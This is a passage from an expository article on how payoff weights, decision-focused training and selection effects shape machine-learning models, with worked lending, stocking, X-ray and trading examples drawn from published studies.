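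Suppose the lender has only two past customers and one measure of risk, x. The customer at x = −1 repaid and the one at x = +1 defaulted. The model computes a raw score, ax + b, and predicts a default when the score is above zero. It classifies both customers correctly as soon as a is larger than the size of b, but the loss never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps raising a. Once the scores are large, the loss with a weight of 9 on the default is very close to

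9e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−(a − b)).

Gradient descent balances the two terms at b = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. After that, b stays constant while a grows. The boundary, where the score is zero, is at x = −b/a, so it moves back toward the midpoint between the two customers, where it would have been without weights.

| Size of a | Boundary with a weight of 9 in training | Boundary with no weight and a 10% cutoff |
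|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

A weight multiplies the loss, and the loss shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so a weight of 9 always has the same effect as lowering the score by 2.2 points. That is a large change when scores are around 5 but a small one when they are around 20.

The last column shows ex post weighting. An output of 10% corresponds to a raw score of −2.2, so moving the cutoff to 10% also shifts the boundary by a fixed amount of score, and this effect fades at the same rate. Once nearly all of a network's outputs are close to 0% or 100%, payoffs change few decisions, whether they are applied during training or afterward.

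The effect of the weights fades very slowly, because a grows with the logarithm of the training time. In this example, reaching a = 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching a = 5, and reaching a = 20 takes about 22,000 times as many as reaching a = 10. In the experiments, the weights began to lose their effect only long after the networks had classified every training example correctly. BERT took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights, but people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Some image networks took 200 epochs, whereas an earlier study that relied on weights had trained for ten. Many networks in practice therefore stop training while the weights still have an effect.

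### Ways to keep the effect

L2 regularization, like stopping early, keeps the scores from growing without limit, in this case by penalizing the sum of the squared parameters. In the two-customer example, a penalty that holds a at 5 leaves the boundary at −0.22, and a weaker one that lets a reach 10 leaves it at −0.11. The lender would get two different lending policies from the same weight of 9. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect, but they objected that nobody knows how to choose the penalty that gives a weight its intended meaning.

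Dropout, which switches off a random half of a network's hidden units at each step, did not restore the effect of the weights, and it doesn't penalize large scores. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network for each batch of examples, seemed to preserve the effect. A deep image network with batch normalization still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, while without it their effect faded as usual. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain the difference, since the scores grew large in both cases.

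*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these tests on artificial data and CIFAR-10, and again found that weights have an effect early in training that then fades. L2 regularization helped restore the effect when two classes were the same size, but not when one class was rare. Rare classes are a common reason for using weights, so L2 regularization isn't a dependable fix.

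Deleting examples works differently from weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the network's predictions shifted markedly toward the other class, and weights meant to compensate didn't shift them back. Counting each repaid loan as a ninth of an example gives the same loss on average as keeping only one repaid loan in nine, and for a small model with plenty of data the two methods give similar results. The results differ for a network that fits every training example, because deleting a loan removes a point that the decision boundary had to go around. The drawback of deletion is that the lender would discard most of its records of good customers.

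Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved much of what Byrd and Lipton had observed. For a linear model and separable data, the gap between the trained boundary's direction and the widest-margin one is at most proportional to

(log n + D + M) / (γ log t),

where n is the number of examples, t the number of training steps and γ the widest possible margin. All the weights lie between 1/M and M. The log t is the same slow fading as in the two-customer example.

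D measures how far the weights are from those of the widest-margin solution, which puts weight only on cases close to the boundary. Weights that emphasize these hard cases make training converge faster. The lender's weights depend on money instead, so they would speed up training only if they happened to emphasize the same cases.

The result for neural networks is weaker. As the L2-style penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin approaches the widest possible one whatever the payoff weights. But two networks with equal margins could still have different boundaries, and the proof excludes some common designs. When no boundary can separate the data, the weights permanently affect a linear model's solution, which is why they matter for small models. Xu and colleagues expect early stopping and strong regularization to preserve the weights' effect, but they warn that this may not improve results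 on new data.

Other researchers have moved the weight inside the loss, where its effect doesn't fade. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) credits Kini and colleagues with showing that this works with their vector scaling loss, which multiplies each class's raw scores by a separate factor before computing the loss. If the lender halves the defaulter's score in the two-customer example, the terms balance when the defaulter's margin is twice the other customer's. Then a + b = 2(a − b), so b = a/3, and the boundary stays at −1/3 however large a becomes.

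The factor is harder to choose than a weight. A weight of 9 corresponds to a break-even probability of 10%, but a boundary a third of the way along the gap between two customers doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The lender would have to try several factors and see which earned the most on loans it had kept out of training.

### Weights and the order of learning

Weights that make no difference in the end can still change what a network learns first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but not the two rare digits from each other until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size,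 the network was improving evenly on all four by step 70.

They explain this with a simplified model in which the time needed to learn a distinction depends on class size. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the model learns to tell the common ones apart √R times sooner, or about three times sooner for R = 10. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its size removes this difference in timing, and the weighted and unweighted models still reach the same solution. By the same formula, weights fully inverse to class size make the model learn the rare distinctions first.

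Taking the square root of the weights is one case of a common method, which is to raise them to a power between 0 and 1. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe how this makes the results more stable but adds some bias. The square root reduces a weight of 99 to about 10.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model is less useful to the lender because loans have only two outcomes, which leaves one distinction to learn and no order of learning to change. Their experiment also took the unweighted network's highest output as its answer, without correcting for the rarity of some digits. A correction might have separated common digits from rare ones earlier, but it couldn't have separated the two rare digits before the network had learned to tell them apart.

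### X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues' theory predicts that heavy weights can weaken a network's incentive to learn. They compared weighted training with ex post weighting on chest X-rays and CIFAR images.

The X-ray data had 91,324 images, each labelled with one of 14 diseases or with none. The network had 121 layers and had already been trained on ordinary photographs. In one version, a chosen disease counted 99 times as much as any other class during training. In the other, the network was trained on plain cross-entropy, and its outputs were then converted with the formula for the best weighted output. The weights were scaled so that a network using only the class frequencies would have the same loss in both versions.

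For the photographs, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They put the payoff weight on the hardest category in each dataset, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

They ran each experiment five times and measured the weighted loss and the classification utility, which is the average payoff when a correct answer on the favored class earns 99 times as much as a correct answer on any other. In a further X-ray test, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

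| Favored class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
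| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had a lower average loss than weighted training in every case, even though the weighted network had trained on that loss. In every case except infiltration, the worst run of ex post weighting beat the best run of weighted training.

The decisions improved much less. Utility rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 0.1% for cats, and did not rise for cardiomegaly or infiltration. This is partly because a better probability often doesn't change which class ranks first. The pneumonia figure is uncertain because only about 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. The test set therefore had some 50 or 60 cases, each counting 99 times, so a few images can noticeably change the average. The worst of the five ex post runs and the best of the five weighted runs both scored 0.296.

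Each figure in the table is also the best a run reached on the test images at any point in training. A hospital can't choose its stopping point that way, because it doesn't yet know how its future patients will turn out. Picking the best point inflates the results of both methods, especially the one with more erratic results. This can't explain the pneumonia loss, where ex post weighting was ahead at every epoch in every run, but it could explain some of the smaller differences in utility.

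Weighted training might also have done better with its own settings, since both versions used the same standard ones. About one in 20 batches of 16 X-rays includes a pneumonia case, and in those batches that single image counts for more than six times as much as the other 15 combined. Such uneven updates might require smaller steps or larger batches. Heavy weights also reduce the effective sample size.

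Weighted training beat plain training when Autor and colleagues left the plain network's outputs uncorrected. In the pneumonia test, the weighted network had a significantly lower weighted loss and higher utility. An engineer who can't adjust a model's outputs after training is therefore better off using the weights.

A weight as moderate as the lender's may do hardly any harm. The pneumonia networks of Caplin and colleagues, which only had to tell pneumonia from its absence, did worse after training with heavier weights, but the differences were small. The table gives the lowest loss that someone could reach on each measure using what each network had learned:

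| Measured by a loss weighted | Trained at 7 to 3 | Trained at 9 to 1 | Trained at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The lender's weights of 9 to 1 raised the loss by less than 0.1% compared with the mildest weights, and weights of 99 to 1 raised it by only about 0.4%. Autor and colleagues infer that the harm grows with the number of classes, which fits their theory.

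### Whether the unweighted model could use the payoffs

A comparison is good evidence that payoff weights help only if the unweighted model could use the payoffs too. Ho and Wookey's experiment with handwritten digits is weak evidence because they never moved the unweighted networks' cutoff to the break-even probability.

*Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) compared putting costs into training, into the decision rule, or into both. It used nine real data sets, from areas such as card fraud, direct mail and credit, where the cost of a mistake varies from case to case. The decision rule generally mattered more than the training loss, and using costs only in the decision rule generally did better than using them in the loss or in both. The methods included logistic regression, a small model of the kind that ought to gain most from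 weights. The results are therefore strong evidence for ex post weighting, which applies costs only after training, in everyday business data, but weaker evidence about very large networks.

Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical case for weights in *Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment*. They calculate a weight for each example from the payoffs, then run any standard method, from logistic regression to deep learning. They prove that the excess cost of a deep network trained this way shrinks about as fast as possible as the data grow. The proof uses the hinge loss, which trains the network only to put each case on the correct side of the boundary. The payoffs therefore have to enter during training, because the network doesn't produce a probability to compare with a cutoff afterwards.

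They used the recipe to predict which of 8,227 criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. Raising the penalty for wrongly flagging an African American defendant brought the groups' false alarm rates closer together. They compared different weights with one another, but not with an unweighted model that had a separate cutoff for each group. Such a model might have achieved the same balance.

The live advertising test by Vasile and colleagues is the best evidence that weighted training can help when decisions already use the payoffs. A bidder multiplies the predicted chance of a sale by the sale's value whether or not training was weighted, and weighting still produced a 2% gain. But those weights, unlike the lender's weight of 9, didn't distort the probabilities.

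### Harmful early, irrelevant late

The findings that weights can do harm and that they eventually stop mattering are compatible because they come from different stages of training. The X-ray networks reached their best results within the first ten epochs, and Autor and colleagues stopped at 40, whereas in Byrd and Lipton's tests the weights often took 100 epochs or more to lose their effect. The X-ray network also used batch normalization, which had kept weights effective for 1,000 epochs in Byrd and Lipton's tests.

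The studies also measured different things. Byrd and Lipton counted how many pictures the networks put in each class, but two networks can sort pictures identically while giving them quite different probabilities. The weighted loss in the X-ray tests depends on those probabilities, which is one reason the gaps in loss were much larger than the gaps in decisions.

The X-ray results are harder to reconcile with those of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, who found that weights help at the same early stage. Much of the disagreement arises because they left the unweighted network's outputs uncorrected, and weighted training beat uncorrected outputs on the X-rays too. The closest thing to a direct test is the X-ray comparison with inverse-frequency weights, the kind they used on the digits. There, the unweighted network with corrected outputs had a lower loss and a slightly higher utility than the weighted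 one. Weights could still help a network that starts from random parameters and has only ten examples of each rare class, a much harder starting point than the X-ray network had.

Training the weighted network until the effect of the payoff weights fades wouldn't help, because by then the loss on new X-rays would be well past its lowest point. A hospital or lender that stops training when the loss on held-out cases is lowest will usually stop while the payoff weights still matter.

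## How flawed models, scarce data and rare large payoffs affect the choice

The lender who could use only one fact about each applicant earned 5,000 dollars more by choosing that fact for profit instead of forecast quality. The X-ray networks were far more flexible, and they generally did at least as well when they learned probabilities first. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that this is the pattern to expect. They compare three ways of turning past data into a decision:

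- Ordinary estimation fits a model by maximum likelihood and then makes the best decision for the fitted model.
- Decision-focused training picks the model parameters whose decisions would have paid best on the past data.
- The model-free method skips the model and picks the decision that would have paid best on the past data.

With enough data, the ranking of the three methods depends on whether the model can represent the true distribution. If it can, ordinary estimation has the lowest average regret and the model-free method the highest. If it cannot, the order reverses. When the model is correct, ordinary estimation is also no more likely than either of the other methods to exceed any given level of regret.

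### A shop that has to guess demand

Their main simulations use a stocking problem in which a shop orders goods before it knows the day's demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each missed sale costs 5, so the best order covers demand five days out of six.

Suppose demand for a product follows a bell curve with an unknown average and a standard deviation of 1. The best order is then 0.97 above the average. Ordinary estimation averages past demand and adds 0.97. Decision-focused training picks the order that would have cost least on past days, which is the level that would have covered demand on five-sixths of them. Both approach the best order as data accumulates, but the average uses every day's demand in full, while the five-sixths level depends mostly on the few days when demand was close to it. After n days, the squared error of the order averages 1/n with ordinary estimation and about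 2.2/n with decision-focused training.

Near the best order, the cost curve is flat, so the regret here is about 0.75 times the squared error. The average regret is therefore 0.75/n for ordinary estimation and 1.67/n for decision-focused training, which needs 2.2 times as much data to do equally well. In the general proof, regret is also roughly quadratic in the parameter errors, and by the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood gives the smallest such errors that large samples allow.

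Now suppose the shop wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary estimation still gets the average right, but the shop then orders 1.93 above it instead of 0.97. The shop overstocks and loses about 0.50 a day, on top of an unavoidable cost of 1.50, however much data it collects. Decision-focused training still finds the right order, because it settles on an average 0.97 too low, which cancels the error in the standard deviation. Statisticians use "bias" for a lasting error like this overstocking and "variance" for the error from having a limited sample. Ordinary estimation has the lowest variance, but decision-focused training has less bias when the model is wrong.

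Decision-focused training can only correct what its parameters allow. In one simulation, Elmachtoub and colleagues gave the shop five products, with average demand of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and a model with one unknown number that sets all five averages. In the flawed version, the model assumes standard deviations that run from 5 down to 1, when all of them are really 1. Working out the large-sample formulas for this shop gives the following daily regret, compared with a total cost of 7.5 for perfect orders:

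| Method | Correct model, 50 days of data | Wrong standard deviations, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimation | 0.015 | 7.6 |
| Decision-focused training | 0.033 | 6.8 |
| Model-free | 0.17 | 0 |

With the flawed model, decision-focused training removes only a tenth of the damage, because one number can't correct five orders that are wrong by different amounts. The model-free method has to learn five separate orders, which greatly worsens its results when the model is right but lets it avoid the model's errors when the model is wrong.

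The theorems concern large samples, but the simulations produced the same rankings with 10 to 50 days of data. The rankings also held when the shop had limited storage and in a separate problem about choosing investments. When demand depended on observed features, the simulations needed more data, but ordinary estimation again did better with a correct model and decision-focused training did better with a flawed one.

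### Models that are only slightly wrong

Every real model is wrong somewhere, so the theorem seems to favor training on the payoff when there is enough data, which can mean a lot of data. Suppose the shop with one product assumes a standard deviation that is too high by a fraction e. Its average regret is about 0.75 × (1/n + 0.94e²) with ordinary estimation and still 1.67/n with decision-focused training. The two are equal when e is about 1.14/√n.

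| Days of data | Error in the standard deviation at which the two methods tie |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% |

A shop with 50 days of data should therefore use ordinary estimation unless its assumption is off by more than 16%.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to a broad class of problems. The paper studies model errors about as large as the sampling noise by treating the error as shrinking as the data grow.

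| Model's error compared with sampling noise | Lowest bias | Lowest variance | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | All close to zero | Ordinary estimation | Ordinary estimation |
| About the same | Model-free | Ordinary estimation | Depends on the problem |
| Larger | Model-free | All close to zero | Model-free |

Decision-focused training falls between ordinary estimation and the model-free method on both bias and variance, so it can have the lowest total when neither dominates. In the stocking simulations, ordinary estimation had the lowest regret when the model was nearly right, the model-free method had the lowest when it was badly wrong, and decision-focused training had the lowest in between. The theory doesn't guarantee that result, and the simulations tested only two kinds of model error.

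They also show that some errors in a model do almost no harm. If the truth differs from the model in a way that closely resembles a change in the model's parameters, ordinary estimation adjusts the parameters and the bias in the decision becomes negligible. For example, a shop may assume that demand follows a symmetric bell curve with an unknown average when demand is slightly lopsided. If the lopsidedness looks much like a small shift in the average, the shop's orders will be nearly right. A goodness-of-fit test might reject such a model even though it is adequate for the decision.

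In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) split regret, which varies from one data set to another, into a long-run part that remains however large the sample size n, and two parts that shrink in proportion to 1/√n and 1/n. Decision-focused training never has a larger long-run part than ordinary estimation, and its 1/√n part is always zero, which they call a "universal double benefit".

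The 1/√n part is zero for decision-focused training because it ends at the lowest point of the cost curve that its model can reach, where a small error in either direction adds little cost. Ordinary estimation with a flawed model ends on a slope, where a small error changes the cost more. For the shop that assumes a standard deviation of 2 and has 50 days of data, ordinary estimation gives a regret of about 0.50 a day, give or take 0.12 depending on which days the shop observed. Decision-focused training gives a regret of about 0.03 a day.

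When the model is nearly right, both of these benefits are tiny and the 1/n term determines which method does better. Ordinary estimation then has the advantage and is less likely to produce an extremely large regret.

All these results assume a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data, which isn't true of a neural network with more parameters than training examples. Elmachtoub and colleagues warned in 2023 that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, flawed one does better on limited data.

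### Why forecasting first can learn faster

If the model is right, regret in the stocking problem shrinks in proportion to 1/n under either method, and the methods differ only by a constant factor. The gap can be much larger in linear problems, where the payoff is proportional to the amount of each action. The lender's decision is linear because approving half of a loan would earn half as much on average. The delivery company's choice of route is also linear.

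Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compare training on the decision with what they call the plug-in method, which fits a forecast by least squares and then optimizes as if it were exact. If the model can represent the truth, the worst-case regret of both methods shrinks at about the same rate, 1/√n. But the worst case assumes an unlimited supply of close calls, where the best two actions pay almost the same. For the lender, these are applicants with a risk very close to 10%. If the share of cases whose payoffs are within a distance d of a tie is proportional to d raised to the power α, the guaranteed rates are faster and different:

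| α | Training on the decision | Plug-in method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.5) |
| 1 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−1) |
| 2 | n^(−0.75) | n^(−1.5) |

If applicants' risks are spread smoothly around 10%, then α is 1.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem where every case has a number x between −1 and 1, and the better of two actions depends only on whether x is positive. The model has to learn the cutoff, which is truly at 0, and placing it at a distance t from 0 causes a regret of t²/2. The plug-in method estimates the cutoff by averaging all the observed payoffs, and its average regret is 1/(2n). Training on the decision keeps whichever cutoff would have given the highest total payoff on the past cases. Any two cutoffs between the same neighboring cases lead to identical decisions on those cases, so this method can't distinguish between them and throws away most of the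 information in the payoffs.

In 500 simulations at each of a range of sample sizes n from 32 to 2,048, regret shrank in proportion to n^(−1.02) with the plug-in method and n^(−0.669) with training on the decision, almost exactly matching the theoretical rates. Increasing the data 64-fold therefore cut regret about 70-fold with the plug-in method but only about 16-fold with training on the decision. The same paper proves that no method can beat the slower rate in general if it assumes only that the best decision rule is among its candidates. Regret shrinks faster with the plug-in method because that method also assumes that the model can represent the payoffs themselves.

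A second experiment tested what happens when that assumption fails. The task was to find the lowest-cost path through a 5 × 5 grid of points, where the costs depended on five features through a fifth-degree polynomial. Training directly on regret was computationally infeasible, so the experiment used the SPO+ loss as a substitute. Least squares had lower regret than SPO+ when the model contained the right polynomial terms, but higher regret when the model was linear. With a flexible kernel method, which can approximate almost any smooth curve, least squares again had lower regret than SPO+ and did only slightly worse than it had with the correct model.

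The kernel result is most relevant to neural networks, which are also flexible without being exactly right. It suggests that someone with a poor linear model may gain more by replacing the model than by changing the loss. Hu and colleagues note that training on the decision finds the best decisions the linear model can give, but that these may still be bad. They also point out that the proof that SPO+ leads to the best decisions requires a model that can represent the truth, which is the case where they expect least squares to do better anyway.

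Which cases the data cover matters as well as how much data there is. In Liu's two-route example, the better route changes at around x = 1, and Liu recommends collecting data between 0 and 2. Observations beyond 4 mainly improve the forecast where the uncertain route is clearly better, and fitting a straight line to them may make the estimated crossing point less accurate. By the same reasoning, a lender with a limited model should pay for extra information about applicants with a risk of around 10% rather than those who are obviously safe.

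### How weights reduce the effective sample size

Payoff weights make scarce data scarcer, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the result. Suppose we take a weighted average of measurements that all have the same random error, with variance v. The variance of the average is v × Σw² / (Σw)², where w stands for the weights. An unweighted average of m measurements has a variance of v/m. The two are equal when

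m = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the effective sample size.

The lender's 1,000 loans include 50 defaults with a weight of 9 and 950 repaid loans with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,400 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 1,400² / 5,000 = 392. For a hospital with 10 positive X-rays among 1,000, weighting positives 99 to 1 over negatives gives an effective sample size of 1,980² / 99,000, or about 40.

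| Data and weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 50 defaults in 1,000 loans, weighted 9 to 1 | 392 |
| 10 positives in 1,000, weighted 99 to 1 | 40 |
| 10 positives in 1,000, weighted by the square root of 99 | 600 |
| 1,000 loans, one of them 100 times as large as the rest, weighted by size | 110 |
| The same loans, with weights capped at 10 | 926 |

The last three rows show why people reduce large weights. A single very large loan cuts the effective sample size by almost 90%. Capping the weights restores most of it, but the capped training loss no longer matches the money at stake.

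Weighting by the size of a return also shrinks the effective sample. If daily returns follow a bell curve centered on zero, weighting 1,000 days by the size of each day's move leaves an effective sample of 637. Real returns have more extreme days than a bell curve does. With a common fat-tailed curve, the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the effective sample is about 405, which is a reason for caps like Guo and Qiu's.

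The formula is only a rule of thumb for classifiers, because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the random errors, and the lender's weights depend on whether each loan defaulted. If the lender only wants to know the overall default rate, weighting doesn't reduce its precision, since it can convert the weighted output back into the exact share of defaults. If it already knows how the odds of default for the 150 riskiest applicants compare with those for the other 850, and has to estimate only the general level of risk, weighting leaves it with the precision of about 770 unweighted loans. That is a real reduction, but much smaller than the formula implies. Removing the weights doesn't solve the hospital's problem either, because 10 positive X-rays are very few to learn from with any loss function.

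### Payoffs that reflect luck

Weighting past choices by their realized payoffs can also favor the wrong action. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 10 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. A system learns to imitate a record of past choices in which both actions were tried equally often, giving more weight to the choices that paid more.

If each past choice is weighted by its payoff, the safe action gets an average weight of 1 per try and the gamble gets 0.5, so the system picks the safe action two-thirds of the time. If it then repeats the process on new data from its own choices, the odds in favor of the safe action double each round. Luck doesn't affect the result in the long run, because weights proportional to the payoffs average out to the gamble's true worth.

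Many methods weight each outcome by the exponential of its payoff, which keeps every weight positive and puts more emphasis on the best outcomes. If a safe action always pays 1, it gets a weight of e¹, about 2.7. A gamble that pays 10 with a 5% chance and 0 otherwise gets e¹⁰, about 22,026, when it wins and 1 when it loses, for an average of 1,102. The system picks the gamble 99.8% of the time, although it earns half as much on average.

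Dividing the payoffs by a number called the temperature before taking the exponential makes the weights milder. In this example, the safe action becomes the more common choice only when the temperature is above about 7. Even then, its share never rises much above 50.5% in a single round, because weights mild enough to limit the influence of lucky wins also hardly distinguish between the two actions.

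The problem appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its actions bring. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, imitates past actions in proportion to a transformed reward. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng and colleagues, 2019) uses exponential weights and first subtracts the average payoff expected in each situation. Subtracting the average helps when some situations are better than others, but it doesn't remove luck from a single payoff. In the example, the subtraction lowers both actions' payoffs by the same amount, which divides all the weights by the same factor and leaves the gamble at 99.8%.

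*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) examined a related family of methods that includes Decision Transformer. These methods train a network to predict which action was taken in past episodes that ended with a given total reward, then ask it for the actions that go with a high total. In the example, every past choice that paid 10 was a gamble, so a system asked for a payoff of 10 always gambles, and it gets 0.5 on average.

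One remedy is to group past episodes in a way that doesn't depend on the environment's random events, and to label each episode with its group's average reward. All the gambles in the example would then have the label 0.5, and asking for the highest available reward would lead to the safe action. On tasks that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a randomized opponent, this brought the requested and achieved rewards much closer together. The averaging has to come before any step that exaggerates large payoffs. Exponential weights on the average payoffs in the example, 1 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, favor the safe action by 62% to 38%.

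Averaging takes a lot of data when large payoffs are rare, though. If the record contains only 20 tries of the gamble, there is a 7.5% chance that it won at least three times and looks better than the safe action. With 200 tries, the chance of a misleading average falls to about 0.1%. If the system is given the size of the prize, a loss that depends only on probabilities has an advantage, because the system only has to learn how often the gamble wins.

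### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Selection turns luck into a systematic error. The Sharpe ratio that a trading strategy shows over one year has a standard error of about 1, so a worthless strategy will often show 0.5 or −1 by chance. If someone tests many worthless strategies on past data, which traders call backtesting, and keeps the best one, its expected Sharpe ratio is:

| Strategies tested | One year of data | Five years | Ten years |
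|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The best of 100 therefore looks excellent after a year, and its true Sharpe ratio is zero.

Training on profit makes the same kind of selection, with gradient descent searching a continuous range of strategies. Suppose a model weights 50 worthless signals to maximize the Sharpe ratio over ten years. The square of the best ratio is about the number of signals divided by the number of years, or 50/10, so the model reaches a ratio of about 2.2 on the training data and zero afterwards. Forecasting models overfit too. In Bengio's 1998 experiment, the profit-trained and squared-error networks each kept only about a third of their training-period lead over buy-and-hold in the test periods.

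The table's results depend on the assumption that the strategies are independent of one another. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect of selection in Orcetra, their own software that automatically searches for a good prediction model. Orcetra had beaten two established competitors on 57.1% of 513 data sets, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But it had scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best score, and it had used a median of 120 seconds per data set when the limit was 60.

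When part of the comparison was repeated with equal computing time and without selection on the test data, Orcetra's win rate on those data sets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what each of three equally good systems would get. Selection accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the drop, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. On average, selection inflated accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent errors predicted. All the candidates were scored on the same test cases, so a lucky set of cases raised every score and didn't change which was highest.

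Chance inflates the best result less when the trading strategies resemble one another. If the returns of the 100 worthless strategies had a correlation of 0.8, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one after a year would be 1.1 instead of 2.5, which is still misleading.

Backtests of real strategies have predicted later results less well than these corrections might suggest. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) studied 888 strategies that users of the trading platform Quantopian had written and backtested, each with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the bigger the gap between the backtest and later results. However, a Sharpe ratio measured over six months would be noisy even for strategies that had never been tuned.

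Predictors of stock returns tend to weaken after the period in which they were studied. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors reported in academic papers. Returns were 26% lower after each paper's data ended and 58% lower after publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selection and attribute the rest of the decline to investors trading on the published findings.

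*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction that compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the one expected by luck from the best of all the attempts, instead of with zero. If a strategy was the best of 100 and has a Sharpe ratio of 3.0 after a year, it is only half a standard error above the benchmark of 2.5. The method also adjusts for lopsided returns and extreme days, which matters for strategies that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot. But it needs the number of attempts, and traders seldom record the ones they abandon.

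Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, suggest a simpler rule, that new predictors of stock returns should have a t-statistic (the result divided by its standard error) of at least 3 instead of the usual 2. For a trading strategy, that means a Sharpe ratio of 3 over one year or 1 over nine years.

Long records give more protection than any of these adjustments. Yuan and Zhang tested their network over 35 years, a period in which the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.55. Luck in selection therefore can't explain their ratio of 4.06, although trading costs wiped out most of that ratio. Guo and Qiu's tests lasted six years each. If the strategies they compared had a correlation of 0.8, the difference between two Sharpe ratios would have a standard error of about 0.26. Return weights beat squared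 error by 0.18 in the later period, which is smaller than that standard error. Their lead of about 0.4 over plain cross-entropy appeared in both periods, so it is less likely to be chance.

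## Whether the outputs can still be read as probabilities

Besides approving loans, a lender may need the probability of default to set interest rates or to estimate what next year's defaults will cost. A network trained with a weight of 9 on defaults outputs 79% for a borrower whose real risk is 30%, so the lender can't use that number directly. How easily it can recover the 30% depends on how the payoffs were used in training.

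### Undoing the weights

The formula for the best weighted output is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If q is the true risk and p is the output, then

p / (1 − p) = 9 × q / (1 − q).

The weight multiplies the odds by 9, so the lender can divide them by 9 again. Solving for q gives

q = p / (p + 9(1 − p)),

which turns an output of 0.794 back into 30%.

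The correction is exact if the lender knows the weight and the network has reached its best output. The second condition doesn't require the outputs to reflect everything about each applicant. If 30% of applicants with an output of 0.794 default, the correction is right for them as a group. Caplin and colleagues call this property loss calibration, which means that replacing one output with another wherever it occurs would not lower the weighted loss.

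They checked it on their pneumonia networks, using 112,120 chest X-rays and weights from 7:3 to 99:1. They averaged the outputs of several networks and sorted the X-rays into tenths by output. At every weight, the pneumonia rates in these groups were close to what the formula predicts. Unweighted networks were nearly calibrated without correction.

Only 1.27% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so even the riskiest tenth can't have had a rate above 12.7%. The test therefore doesn't show how well the correction works at a risk of 30%, where it is much more sensitive to small errors in the network's output. With a weight of 99, the correction converts outputs of 0.967, 0.977 and 0.987 to risks of 23%, 30% and 43%.

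The correction can also make the probabilities less accurate. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights fades when training goes on long enough. Once the effect is gone, dividing the odds by 9 would turn an accurate 30% into 4.5%.

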